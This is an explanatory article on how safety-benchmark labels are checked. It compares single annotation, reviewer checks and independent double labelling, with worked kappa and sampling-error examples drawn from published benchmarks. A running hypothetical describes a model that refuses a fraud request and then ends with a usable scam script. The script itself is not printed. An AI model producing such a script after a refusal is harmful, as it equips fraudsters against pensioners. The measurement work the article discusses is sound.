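# Measuring label quality in safety benchmarks labelled by one annotator and checked by a reviewer

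## How model outputs are labelled as harmful, and what label quality means

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for judging a language model's responses. The prompts are meant to elicit harmful responses, for example by asking how to commit fraud or seeking agreement with a hateful view. The benchmark's builders run a model on every prompt, a person or a program marks each response as harmful or not, and the share marked harmful is the model's score. Each prompt and its response form one item, and the mark is the item's label.

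Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure. They object that this rate, which is only a tally of yes-or-no judgements, hides severity, since a nasty insult and a working recipe for a weapon each add one to the count.

MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers, grades models by their percentage of unsafe responses. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a trial version with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. They ran 13 models on it, collected 560,170 responses, and graded each model on a five-point scale. The best grade requires an unsafe response rate of 0.1% or less. The other four depend on how the model compares with a reference model,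 whose own rate was 1.2% overall. The successor benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), keeps the 0.1% threshold for its top grade. Its official test set has 12,000 prompts, so the threshold is 12 unsafe responses, and a few wrong labels can move a model across it.

Safety benchmarks use human labels to score models and to check LLM judges (language models that mark outputs as harmful or safe). In a small benchmark, people can label every response, and the score is a count of their labels. Labelling half a million responses by hand is impractical, so larger benchmarks use an LLM judge, and people label a sample to check how well it performs.

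The MLCommons trial version used LlamaGuard, an openly available safety filter, as its judge. LlamaGuard flagged 27,045 responses (4.8%) as unsafe. Vidgen and colleagues drew 660 flagged responses and 660 unflagged ones, and three annotators labelled all 1,320. By majority vote, the annotators judged 358 of the flagged responses and 88 of the unflagged ones unsafe. LlamaGuard was thus correct on 54% of the flagged responses and 87% of the unflagged ones. These figures assume that the majority vote is correct, so if the annotators missed a kind of harm that LlamaGuard caught, its correct flags would count as mistakes.

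### What an annotator decides

The annotators in that exercise saw the prompt and the response but not the name of the model. Their guidelines, which Vidgen and colleagues published, define an unsafe response as one that creates or increases the risk of harm, or makes the harm more severe. The other label is deliberately "not unsafe" rather than "safe", because it also covers responses that aren't clearly safe. Annotators label a response "unsafe" only if they find something unsafe in it, but a single unsafe part is enough. They label garbled responses too, and also flag them. Annotators must assume that the model is a general-purpose chat assistant and that the user is in North America or Western Europe.

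Guidelines like these gain exceptions over time. The later *AILuminate* version allows a character in a story to encourage a bank robbery, though the assistant itself may not, and allows hateful views to appear in an educational discussion. For medical, legal, financial or electoral matters, the annotator checks only whether the response contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true.

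Suppose a user says he wants to trick a pensioner into giving him her bank details over the phone. The model replies that it cannot help with fraud, spends two paragraphs on the harm such calls do, and ends with a sample call as a warning. The sample is complete enough to use as a script, so the response is unsafe under the any-unsafe-part rule, even though it opens with a refusal. A tired annotator reads the refusal, skims the rest and wrongly marks the response "not unsafe".

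### Four ways to handle that label

Under single annotation alone, nobody checks the first label, so the fraud script goes into the benchmark as harmless. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) used single annotation to check an LLM judge. One annotator labelled 150 responses without seeing the judge's labels, which was a sensible precaution. The annotator confirmed all 14 responses that the judge had called harmful, but agreed with the judge on only 15 of 25 that the team had picked from two of its other categories. These results are informative, but the other ten responses each have only one human label and one automated label, so there is no way to tell from the record whether the annotator or the judge was wrong.

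A format check examines the label field but not the response. A program or a colleague confirms that the field is filled in, holds one of the permitted values, and belongs to the right item, then records a pass or a fail. The label on our fraud script passes because "not unsafe" is a permitted value. The rule-based checks in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for testing safety judges, are similar. They detect inconsistencies and flag doubtful cases for further review, but they do not determine the safety label on their own.

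In a guideline-adherence review, a second person sees the prompt, the response, the guidelines and the first annotator's label, and decides whether that label fits. The file then holds the first label and the reviewer's acceptance or correction. Some responses open with a refusal but go on to provide a fraud script. If the first annotator labelled such a response "not unsafe", a reviewer who reads to the end will catch the mistake, but one who stops at the refusal will accept the wrong label. In either case, the file doesn't record which label the reviewer would have chosen without seeing the first one.

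Some kind of checking stage is fairly common. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, found that 41% of the text-dataset papers that used human annotation had one, though they count several kinds of check. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses a reviewer of this type for its hazard categories. A "Human Category Validator" sees a prompt with a category already attached and judges whether the two are consistent. If they are not, the prompt goes into a category named "Others". Other projects review only part of the data. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), software flags items with large discrepancies after the primary annotation and people review those items again, so this round would not catch errors in unflagged items.

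In independent double labelling, two people label the same item from the same guidelines without seeing each other's labels. If the second annotator reads the fraud script properly, they label it "unsafe", which conflicts with the first annotator's "not unsafe", and somebody has to settle the disagreement. This is called adjudication, and it can be a discussion, an expert's ruling or, with three annotators, a majority vote. If the second annotator also skims the script, the two labels match and the error goes undetected.

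To measure how often annotators agree independently, a project must record their labels before they discuss them. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts labelled every response independently, and the team reviewed disagreements only after it had recorded all the labels. The experts in *Who Judges the Judges?* likewise compared their decisions only after a blind stage. If they had talked first, the recorded labels would agree, but nobody could tell how much of the agreement came from the discussion. A project also loses the evidence of independent agreement if it adjudicates and then discards the original labels. This is one reason to follow the advice, passed on by Klie and colleagues, to publish the individual labels along with the final ones.

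### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

People use "label quality" loosely for several properties, and labels can have one without another. Researchers in content analysis, the branch of social science that sorts texts into categories by hand, have had terms for these properties for decades, and Klie and colleagues apply those terms to datasets for language models.

Labelling is stable when similar items get similar labels, whether they are labelled on the first day or the last. Fatigue, carelessness, changes to the guidelines partway through, and improvement with practice all reduce stability. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, relates stability to whether an individual coder can repeat his or her own earlier work. The direct test is to give the same person the same items again after a gap. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), papers on language data routinely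 report agreement between annotators but rarely, if ever, report an annotator's agreement with himself or herself.

A labelling process is reproducible if different annotators, working from the same instructions, would arrive at the same labels. A finished label does not show whether the process that produced it is reproducible. Krippendorff infers reproducibility from the agreement among coders who work independently, and Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, say the method's basic assumption is that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree.

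Accuracy is different in kind because it has to be measured against correct labels. Klie and colleagues call a label accurate if it adheres to the guidelines and the desired outcome. Somebody has to establish the correct label for a set of items, usually by having a careful person inspect them. The label error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of items inspected. The fraud script labelled "not unsafe" counts as an error even if every annotator on the team would have made the same choice.

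Content analysts often use "reliability" to cover all three properties. In the narrower sense, which Klie and colleagues also use, reliability is how far the labels stay the same when people label the same items again. Reliability in this sense is necessary but not sufficient for valid labels, which are labels that capture what they are supposed to capture.

If every output has one correct label under the guidelines, then labels that people cannot reproduce cannot all be right. Some researchers reject that assumption for many kinds of harm. With only two labels available, each disagreement between two annotators means that one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10 outputs in 100, at least 10 of their 200 labels are wrong.

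High agreement does not show that labels are accurate. Two annotators who both stop reading at the refusal will agree on the wrong label for the fraud script every time. The guidelines themselves can also be a problem. An annotator who follows the *AILuminate* rule on specialised advice to the letter will pass a false medical claim that carries a disclaimer. That label is accurate because it is what the guidelines require, but agreement between annotators who follow them cannot show whether it captures harm.

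### Putting a number on agreement

Yu and colleagues report that 94% of the benchmarks they reviewed include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer. Benchmark builders who take practical steps to address it mostly work on the reliability of the judge or the human labels, by voting and by measuring agreement between annotators.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. If two annotators label 100 outputs and agree that 15 are harmful and 75 are safe, their percent agreement is 90%. Among the remaining 10, each annotator labels five as harmful that the other labels as safe.

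| | Annotator B: harmful | Annotator B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Annotator A: safe | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The annotator and the reviewer agree on 90 of 100 outputs, so percent agreement is 90%. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who each labelled a random fifth of the outputs "harmful", without reading any of them, would still agree quite often.

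Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Here both annotators say "harmful" 20% of the time and "safe" 80% of the time. By chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of outputs and both say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes p_e 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Put differently, chance alone would have brought the pair to 68%, there were 32 points left to gain, and they gained 22 of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

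There is no settled answer on whether 0.69 is good enough. Klie and colleagues list several published scales, including one that classes it as "substantial" and another that requires more than 0.8, and they point out that such cut-offs are arbitrary. They do advise against reporting percent agreement by itself.

All three annotators in the MLCommons exercise gave the same label to 1,127 of the 1,320 responses (85.4%). The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.79, 0.87 and 0.72, an average of 0.79. Vidgen and colleagues call this very high agreement, but they also say their test items were unusually clear-cut. Half of their sample came from responses that LlamaGuard had flagged. The annotators voted about a third of the sample unsafe, a far higher share than in most models' ordinary output, and kappa can be quite different when harmful items are rare.

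A table like the one above requires two labels for each output, from people who could not see each other's choices. A guideline-adherence review can also produce a percentage. If the reviewer lets 95 labels out of 100 stand, the acceptance rate is 95%. This looks much like percent agreement, but it measures how often one person did not object to a label they could already see. The next question is which of the three properties, stability, reproducibility or accuracy, each of the four procedures can show.

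## The case for one annotator and a reviewer

A team that labels each response once and has a reviewer check the labels can give several reasons for not paying for a second, independent set. The same money pays for more labelled items, and one expert may do better than two novices. Fewer people have to read disturbing material. Detailed guidelines leave little to opinion anyway. A reviewer also corrects mistakes that a second label would only reveal.

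### More items for the same money

Suppose a team can afford 10,000 labels and 10% of the model's responses are harmful. The team can label 10,000 responses once or 5,000 responses twice. Either way it has only a sample of what the model might produce, so the measured harm rate would come out a little differently with another sample. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a harm rate p measured on n items, it is

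√(p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 0.1, the standard error is 0.30 percentage points for 10,000 items and 0.42 for 5,000. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, so the team can report its harm rate to within 0.6 points with 10,000 items and 0.8 points with 5,000.

The figure of 0.42 is slightly unfair to double labelling, because it treats the second label as a pure duplicate. If two annotators sometimes differ, averaging their labels cancels some of the random error. When both use "harmful" equally often, the standard error of the averaged labels is

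√(p(1 − p)(1 + κ) / 2n)

where κ is their kappa. A kappa of 0.69 on 5,000 items gives 0.39 points. That is still worse than 0.30, and it stays worse at any kappa above zero, as long as a mistake on one item has nothing to do with a mistake on the next.

But these formulas have no term for wrong labels. They cover only sampling error, which is how much the share of items labelled harmful would vary between samples. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and the annotator skims responses that open with a refusal and so misses a fifth of all the harmful ones, but makes no other mistakes. The measured rate will then settle at 8%. With 10,000 items, the 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 8.5%, which excludes the true rate, and labelling more items only narrows the interval around the wrong number. This habit shifts the measured rate by 2 percentage points, whereas single labelling reduced the standard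 error by 0.12 points.

A defender can fairly reply that the reviewer will correct some of these labels. If the reviewer catches half of the missed responses, the measured rate rises to 9%. Researchers have tested in experiments how many such errors reviewers catch when they can see the first label.

Review costs money as well. Klie and colleagues recommend a validation step, but they advise teams on a limited budget to weigh both validation and extra labels against labelling more items. If a review takes half as long as a label, a budget of 10,000 labels covers about 6,700 reviewed items, with a standard error of 0.37 points. If it takes as long as a label, the budget covers 5,000 items, the same as double labelling. A partial review keeps most of the saving. If the team reviews 15% of items and each review costs as much as a label, it can afford about 8,700 items, with a standard error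 of 0.32 points. However, it could get independent second labels on that 15% for the same price. Cost is therefore a good reason not to label everything twice, but it doesn't favour a reviewer over a second annotator on a subsample.

### Items against raters

Some of the best evidence for one label per item comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three translators rating every system's output on each document. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked whether a repeat study would rank the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

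Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were far more stable when the same person rated every system's output for a given source text. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. A safety team with one label per item can do the same by giving one annotator all the models' responses to a prompt, so that a strict annotator's judgments affect every model and not just some of them.

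This evidence has limits for safety benchmarks. Riley and colleagues used expert raters and warn that their advice may not suit others. They also studied only rankings, not the absolute quality of a single system. A ranking can still be correct when an annotator is equally lenient with every model, but that leniency makes a grade based on a fixed threshold, such as the top grade in *AILuminate*, unreliable.

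Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same trade-off with data closer to safety work. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of real ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and of the safety of chatbot conversations. They used it to simulate human raters and two AI models, one of which matched people's responses better. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and measured how reliably a statistical test could tell the two AI models apart.

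The best split depended on how they scored the models. When they counted how often a model matched the most common human label, one rater per item, or very few, was usually best. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, with a total of 2,500 labels, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one label on each of 2,500 items, but only 70% with five labels on each of 500.

When Pandita and colleagues compared the full spread of human responses instead of counting matches, many raters per item worked better. For the toxicity data, 1,000 labels with 120 raters per item were enough to separate the models, whereas counting matches took 2,500 labels. But those 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments, far too few for a benchmark that has to cover many kinds of harm. The results also come from simulations, which Pandita and colleagues say they have not validated with newly collected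 ratings.

Other work tends to favour more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, at a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often insufficient, though they still prefer more items over more raters when the aim is only to match the majority label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that statistical significance is harder to reach once the analysis accounts for how individual raters behave. The 0.30-point figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a team whose labels all come from one person.

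The budget argument is reasonably sound if each response has one correct label under the guidelines and mistakes are mostly random, but it fails if the benchmark is meant to record how people's judgments of harm differ.

It also matters whether the labels are for training or testing. Pandita and colleagues note that the habit of collecting three to five labels per item came from research on machine learning, not on its evaluation. A safety filter learns from thousands of examples, so one stray wrong label among many similar correct ones may do little damage, and a wider range of examples may be more useful than cleaner labels. This applies only to stray errors. If the annotator misses every fraud script that follows a refusal, the filter may learn to miss them too. In a test set, a wrong label affects the score directly, even if similar items are labelled correctly. A team therefore can't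 defend a benchmark's labels by pointing out that similar labels trained a good filter.

### Experts, exposure and guidelines

Suppose an expert labels 95% of responses correctly and a novice 80%, and novices make their mistakes independently. Two novices will agree on the right label for 64% of responses and on the wrong one for 4%, leaving 32% for somebody else to settle. Even three novices voting by majority are right only about 90% of the time, which is less often than the expert. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives this argument some formal support by showing that a bigger panel of raters is not guaranteed to be more reliable than a smaller one. It recommends obtaining the correct label where one exists, even if only for a sample of items.

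This is a good reason to pay for a specialist in, say, chemical weapons instead of two people who have never studied chemistry. But the team has to know that the specialist is right 95% of the time, and it can't tell 95% from 85% by looking at a file with one label per item.

The argument about disturbing material holds only if the reviewer checks a sample. In a set of 10,000 responses with 1,000 harmful ones, a full second labelling requires someone to read those 1,000 again, but so does a proper review of the whole set. A reviewer who samples 15% still reads about 150 harmful responses. If the team spends the money it saves on labelling more items, the total amount of harmful material people read doesn't fall, and one annotator has to read most of it.

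Clear guidelines are perhaps the strongest argument in principle for using one annotator. Under the MLCommons guidelines, labelling the refusal that ends with a fraud script requires careful reading, not opinion. If any two careful readers would choose the same label, paying for a second one is a waste of money. But the obvious way to check whether guidelines are that clear is to have two people apply them separately, at least on a sample.

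### What reviewers changed in practice

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough review process for a set of 34,248 prompts and conversations that Nvidia built mainly to train safety filters. Two or three times a week, the project's leads rechecked a random 15% of completed items, and often 20% to 30%. (The main text gives a slightly lower range, 10–15% of each batch.) They sent corrections back to the annotators with short explanations. Between batches, annotators had at least one full working day to correct their own labels without seeing anyone else's, and the leads held group training every two weeks or as needed.

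The audits seem a sensible way to catch slips and stop people from repeating them, but they did not replace second labels. Each item had at least three annotations, so Ghosh and colleagues could report agreement of about 74%, even with detailed guidelines and regular training. A team that copied only the audits could still correct errors, but it could not calculate this figure.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted what reviewers changed in *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools. The benchmark tests whether a judge can tell safe records from unsafe ones. An automatic pipeline produced the records and their first labels. Each unsafe record also has three finer labels, for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Five of the researchers then audited the whole set. Two of them independently reviewed each record and its labels, and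 a third settled any disagreement.

The reviewers changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. They changed 165 of the finer labels, spread over 129 of the 497 unsafe records. If these changes were correct, about a quarter of the unsafe records would have had at least one wrong label without review. This is good evidence that review corrects mistakes.

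The five safe-or-unsafe changes are harder to interpret. Perhaps only 0.5% of those labels were wrong, or perhaps the reviewers saw a plausible label and let it pass. Li and colleagues describe the audit as a correction pass, not an agreement study. They did run a small agreement study on the finer labels, in which three people independently labelled 50 unsafe records. Its results can be set beside those of the audit:

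| Finer label | Changed by reviewers in the audit | Independent labels that differed from the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | 64 of 497 (13%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |
| Way the agent failed | 67 of 497 (13%) | 49 of 150 (33%) |
| Resulting harm | 34 of 497 (7%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

Independent annotators disagreed with the final label for how the agent failed far more often than reviewers had changed the original label. Some of those disagreements were probably annotator mistakes, and Li and colleagues also explain that the categories are close in meaning. But a reviewer who sees one of two defensible categories has little reason to change it, so the correction rate can be low even when people don't apply the distinction consistently. The agreement study did not cover the safe-or-unsafe label, so it can't show what the five changes mean.

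Sometimes a project has only one person suited to do the labelling. For their survey of annotation practice, Klie and colleagues recorded the methods described in 591 papers. The first author did all the labelling, with no second annotator, and it took him more than 100 hours. He began with a pilot study and added labels to the scheme as he went. He then went through the papers a second time to apply the complete scheme consistently, and did a validation round with some semi-automatic checks.

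Klie and colleagues call this "not ideal" and explain that the scheme was intricate, the work needed expertise, and time and money were short. Repeated passes are a reasonable way to deal with drift and carelessness, but they are less useful against a misunderstanding, because someone who misreads a category on the first pass can misread it the same way on the third. The paper's claim that several inspections served to "guarantee correctness and consistency" is therefore too strong about correctness.

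### What a team can claim

A team with one annotator and a reviewer can claim that it followed a documented process, that its records are valid and that it corrected the slips it found. To support the claim about its process, it should publish the guidelines and say who labelled the items, who reviewed them and what the reviewer could see. A format check is enough to support the claim that the records are valid.

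For the third, the team should report how many labels the reviewer checked, how it chose them and how many the reviewer changed. Suppose the reviewer checks 1,500 of 10,000 labels at random and changes 45. If all 45 changes were right, at least 3% of the checked labels had been wrong, and the reviewer may have missed others. The team can say that it corrected those 45. At the same rate, about 255 more errors remain in the benchmark among the 8,500 unreviewed labels.

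## The case for a second, independent set of labels

Even a carefully documented review can't show whether another team, given the same guidelines and responses, would have produced the same labels. Supporters of a second, independent set of labels think users of a benchmark need to know this, because a model's score may depend on who did the labelling.

The argument comes from content analysis, where Krippendorff describes how to collect the evidence. An investigator first writes instructions that don't refer to the particular texts to be labelled. Coders then apply the instructions independently to the same texts, and the investigator compares their labels. If the instructions said "the reply to prompt 214 is unsafe", agreement on prompt 214 would show only that both coders had copied the label from the instructions.

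Krippendorff adds that when labels are perfectly replicable, an analyst can also use the instructions in reverse, to infer from a label what the text was like. Most people use a safety benchmark this way. They see that a model gave 300 unsafe responses and rely on the guidelines to know what "unsafe" meant, without opening any of the responses.

Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if different coders consistently produce similar results, we can infer that they understand the guidelines in a similar way and expect them to keep labelling consistently. The same expectation applies to items that only one person has labelled, so a team can learn something about a whole dataset by relabelling part of it. If the coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. Artstein and Poesio compare inconsistent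 coders to witnesses whose disagreement about an event leaves others unsure what happened.

In their view, the level of agreement a study needs depends on its purpose. This seems right for benchmarks. A team that wants to distinguish a model with 5% harmful responses from one with 20% can tolerate more disagreement than a team whose top grade allows 12 unsafe responses in 12,000.

### Why a review doesn't repeat the measurement

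Judging whether someone else's label is acceptable is a different task from judging whether a response is unsafe. A reviewer can check labels well without producing any evidence that they are reproducible.

Take the response that refuses to help with fraud and then ends with a usable phone script. Suppose the project lead, who is also the reviewer, once told the annotator that a script doesn't count if the model presents it as a warning, but nobody wrote this down. The annotator marks all such responses "not unsafe", and the lead accepts every label. An outsider who had only the written guidelines would mark them "unsafe", because a single unsafe part is enough to make a response unsafe. The acceptance rate is 100% even though nobody could reproduce these labels from the guidelines.

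Klie and colleagues, citing Krippendorff, warn that experts or project managers who run pilot studies may rely on implicit knowledge that other annotators don't have. A second annotator who took no part in the team's informal discussions is therefore a better test of the guidelines than a colleague who did.

Kappa calculated from an annotator's labels and a reviewer's corrected ones can't be interpreted as it would be for two independent annotators. Suppose the annotator marks 20 of 100 responses harmful, and the reviewer accepts 95 labels and changes five from safe to harmful. Kappa is then 0.86, but Artstein and Poesio explain that its calculation of chance agreement assumes the coders act independently. A second annotator who marked a random fifth of the responses harmful without reading them would get a kappa of about zero, whereas a reviewer who accepted every label without reading would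 agree with the annotator 100% of the time. If 100% is used as the agreement expected without reading, this reviewer's kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

When a reviewer accepts 95% of the labels, the informative part is the 5% they rejected. The reviewer could have accepted the other 95% after reading them carefully or after hardly reading them.

### When each model has its own annotator

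Independent labels also matter when several people share the labelling. Suppose 10% of the responses from each of two models, X and Y, are harmful. Annotator A labels 5,000 responses from X, reads them all to the end and marks 10% harmful. Annotator B labels 5,000 from Y, skims any that open with a refusal, and marks 8% harmful. Y then appears safer by 2 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is 0.57 points, so the gap is statistically significant even though the two models produce harmful responses at the same rate.

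Statisticians call this confounding. The annotator changes whenever the model changes, so the labels can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. In symbols,

measured gap = (h_X − h_Y) + (b_A − b_B)

where h is a model's true harm rate and b is how far an annotator's measured rate departs from the truth. Here the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2, but the team sees only the total. Differences in strictness can be larger than this: two annotators who labelled the same 1,050 outputs found 161 and 103 harmful ones.

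Random assignment is an easy way to fix the comparison between the models. If the team shuffles all 10,000 responses before assigning them, each annotator gets about half of each model's responses, and both models score about 9%. This removes the false gap, apart from chance variation. But both scores are still a percentage point too low, which matters if the benchmark grades models against a fixed threshold.

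A single annotator can't create this problem, but can create a similar one by labelling model X's outputs in the first week and model Y's in the fourth. Fatigue or a change in the guidelines could then look like a difference in safety between the models. Shuffling the outputs before labelling helps here too.

If items are assigned at random and the team records who labelled what, it can compare the annotators' rates and will notice that A marked 10% harmful and B marked 8%. This shows only the net difference between them, which can be smaller than the number of items they would label differently. In an invented example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort the same 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One coder finds 30 statements and the other finds 40, but they disagree on 30 utterances, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other.

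Suppose instead that each coder had labelled a different set of 100 utterances, and that one had found 30 statements and the other 40. On a shared set, coders with those totals could disagree on as few as 10 utterances in 100 or as many as 70, which puts kappa anywhere from 0.78 to −0.52. Artstein and Poesio can calculate the kappa of 0.35 in their example only because both coders labelled the same utterances. Similarly, two safety annotators could each mark exactly 10% of responses harmful and, on a shared set, never pick the same response. Random assignment spreads such errors evenly over the models, but it can't show how large they are.

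### How often researchers report agreement

Papers often omit measures of label quality. Klie and colleagues surveyed research published up to 2022 and found 298 papers in which people had labelled or written the data. About 52% of these papers reported agreement and 18% reported an error rate. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as "subpar" in about 30%, meaning that these papers at most combined several people's labels and described no agreement, validation, manual inspection or similar measure.

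Klie and colleagues think these figures make the field look better than it is, because they drew their papers from leading conferences and popular datasets. But they could count only what the papers mention, and some teams surely did more than they reported. A single annotator also assigned the ratings, though Klie and colleagues argue that "subpar" is a relatively objective grade, and they gave the better rating when in doubt.

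Only 60% of the papers with manual annotation described the labelling scheme, showed the interface or published the guidelines. An outside team would struggle to repeat the labelling in the rest.

A more recent survey gives little sign of improvement. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long pieces of generated text. Of these, 26 were about safety and jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards). Agreement between annotators was reported in 46% of all the papers, and in 51% of those that reported more than one annotator. The median sample used to measure agreement was 190 items. The two surveys cover different kinds of paper, so they don't establish a trend.

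About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read also used an LLM judge. Reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human labels to check the judge, which is a bad sign for safety benchmarks that do the same.

Mei and colleagues' own method was close to using one annotator and a reviewer. Each annotator labelled a separate batch of papers, and one of the lead researchers spot-checked 105 papers that others had labelled. But during training, three annotators had independently labelled the same five papers. Their yes-or-no answers matched the leads' agreed answers 81% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.51. Five papers is a very small sample, and the figures combine 23 questions, some probably much easier than others. Still, this level of agreement is a reason to be careful with the finer results, and the spot check alone would not have provided it.

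Researchers in a field close to safety benchmarking already often relabel a sample of their data. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) reviews 54 Arabic datasets of hate speech, abuse and other toxic language. In six of them, one selected annotator labelled the whole set. For five of those six, two or three other people labelled a sample so that the team could calculate agreement. For 15 (29%) of all the manually labelled datasets, the creators gave no information about agreement.

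One of those five sets covered adult content on Twitter, and agreement on the "adult" label reached 100%. Bensalem and colleagues find this plausible because such content is easy to recognise.

A team that has no second labels can at least say so. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *VISTA-Bench*, which tests how well models translate the text in images and has 2,228 images in 22 languages. Nine people annotated and checked the images, two of them responsible for quality control. After the initial annotation, the team did two rounds of verification, in which annotators cross-checked one another's work and the quality-control members reviewed it. The paper states that it does not report rates of independent double annotation or estimates of agreement.

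Lv and colleagues are just as open about the reviewers. For some languages they couldn't recruit anyone proficient, so they used people who knew a related language and worked with dictionaries and AI assistance. They say this is not equivalent to independent review by a fluent specialist. Disclosing this doesn't improve the labels, but it keeps readers from mistaking two rounds of review for evidence of reproducibility. The team could perhaps have gone further when testing its LLM judges. It had three people judge translations of 440 images, but it compared the LLM judges with the majority decision and did not report how often the three people agreed.

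### The cost of relabelling a subsample

A second, independent set of labels can provide most of the evidence about whether the guidelines work even if it covers only a subsample, and the rest of the dataset can keep its single labels. Klie and colleagues found that 91 of the 288 agreement values they collected came from datasets labelled this way, though many of the samples were small. They call labelling everything twice the ideal, but the budget argument for single labels is a fair objection to that. Artstein and Poesio say that people who build language datasets seldom consider even two coders enough, except in small studies.

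A team with a budget of 10,000 labels can label 9,500 responses once and have a second annotator label 500 of them again. If 10% of responses are harmful, the standard error of the harm rate rises from 0.30 to 0.31 percentage points, which is negligible. The second annotator reads about 50 harmful responses and, at two minutes a response, needs about 17 hours for all 500.

That is still a burden if the only qualified people are, say, specialists in chemical weapons. A project that can find only one such specialist can test stability, but it can't show that anyone else would read the guidelines the same way. The team would have to report that limitation, as Lv and colleagues did.

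Relabelling a subsample also doesn't show which of the other 9,000 labels are wrong, so a reviewer is still needed. If a team uses both a reviewer and a second annotator, it should keep the first annotator's original labels and compare the second annotator's labels with those. Otherwise it would be comparing one person's unreviewed labels with labels a reviewer had already checked.

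## The case that disagreement about harm is information

Other researchers think that careful, competent people often disagree about harm because their experiences, cultures and tolerance for risk differ. Both positions so far treat disagreement between annotators as a fault in the labels or the guidelines, but if these researchers are right, a single label hides a real spread of opinion, and a low kappa need not mean that anybody worked badly. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls such disagreement "human label variation" and argues that datasets should preserve it.

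### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one written standard whatever they think of it, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own views, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues don't prefer either, but they object to projects that never choose between them, because the resulting labels neither record a range of beliefs nor reflect a single standard.

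The meaning of a disagreement depends on the labelling project's aim. In a prescriptive project, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the team should find out which. In a descriptive project, the disagreement may be a real difference of belief or a mistake, and the team can't tell which, because there is no correct label to check against. Kappa can then measure, at best, how subjective the task is.

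Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| What the group received | Average percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
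| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This is good evidence that a low kappa need not come from bad annotators, since they were assigned to groups at random. The short definition didn't help, and the posts that the group using it disagreed on did not differ systematically from those that the "personal feelings" group disagreed on. Annotators given the definition were probably still relying on their own opinions. A benchmark that gives its annotators a one-line definition of harm may therefore be descriptive in practice, even if its builders intended otherwise.

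### What large groups of raters disagree about

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one set of 350 conversations, they recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across groups defined by age and ethnicity, and had each rater judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

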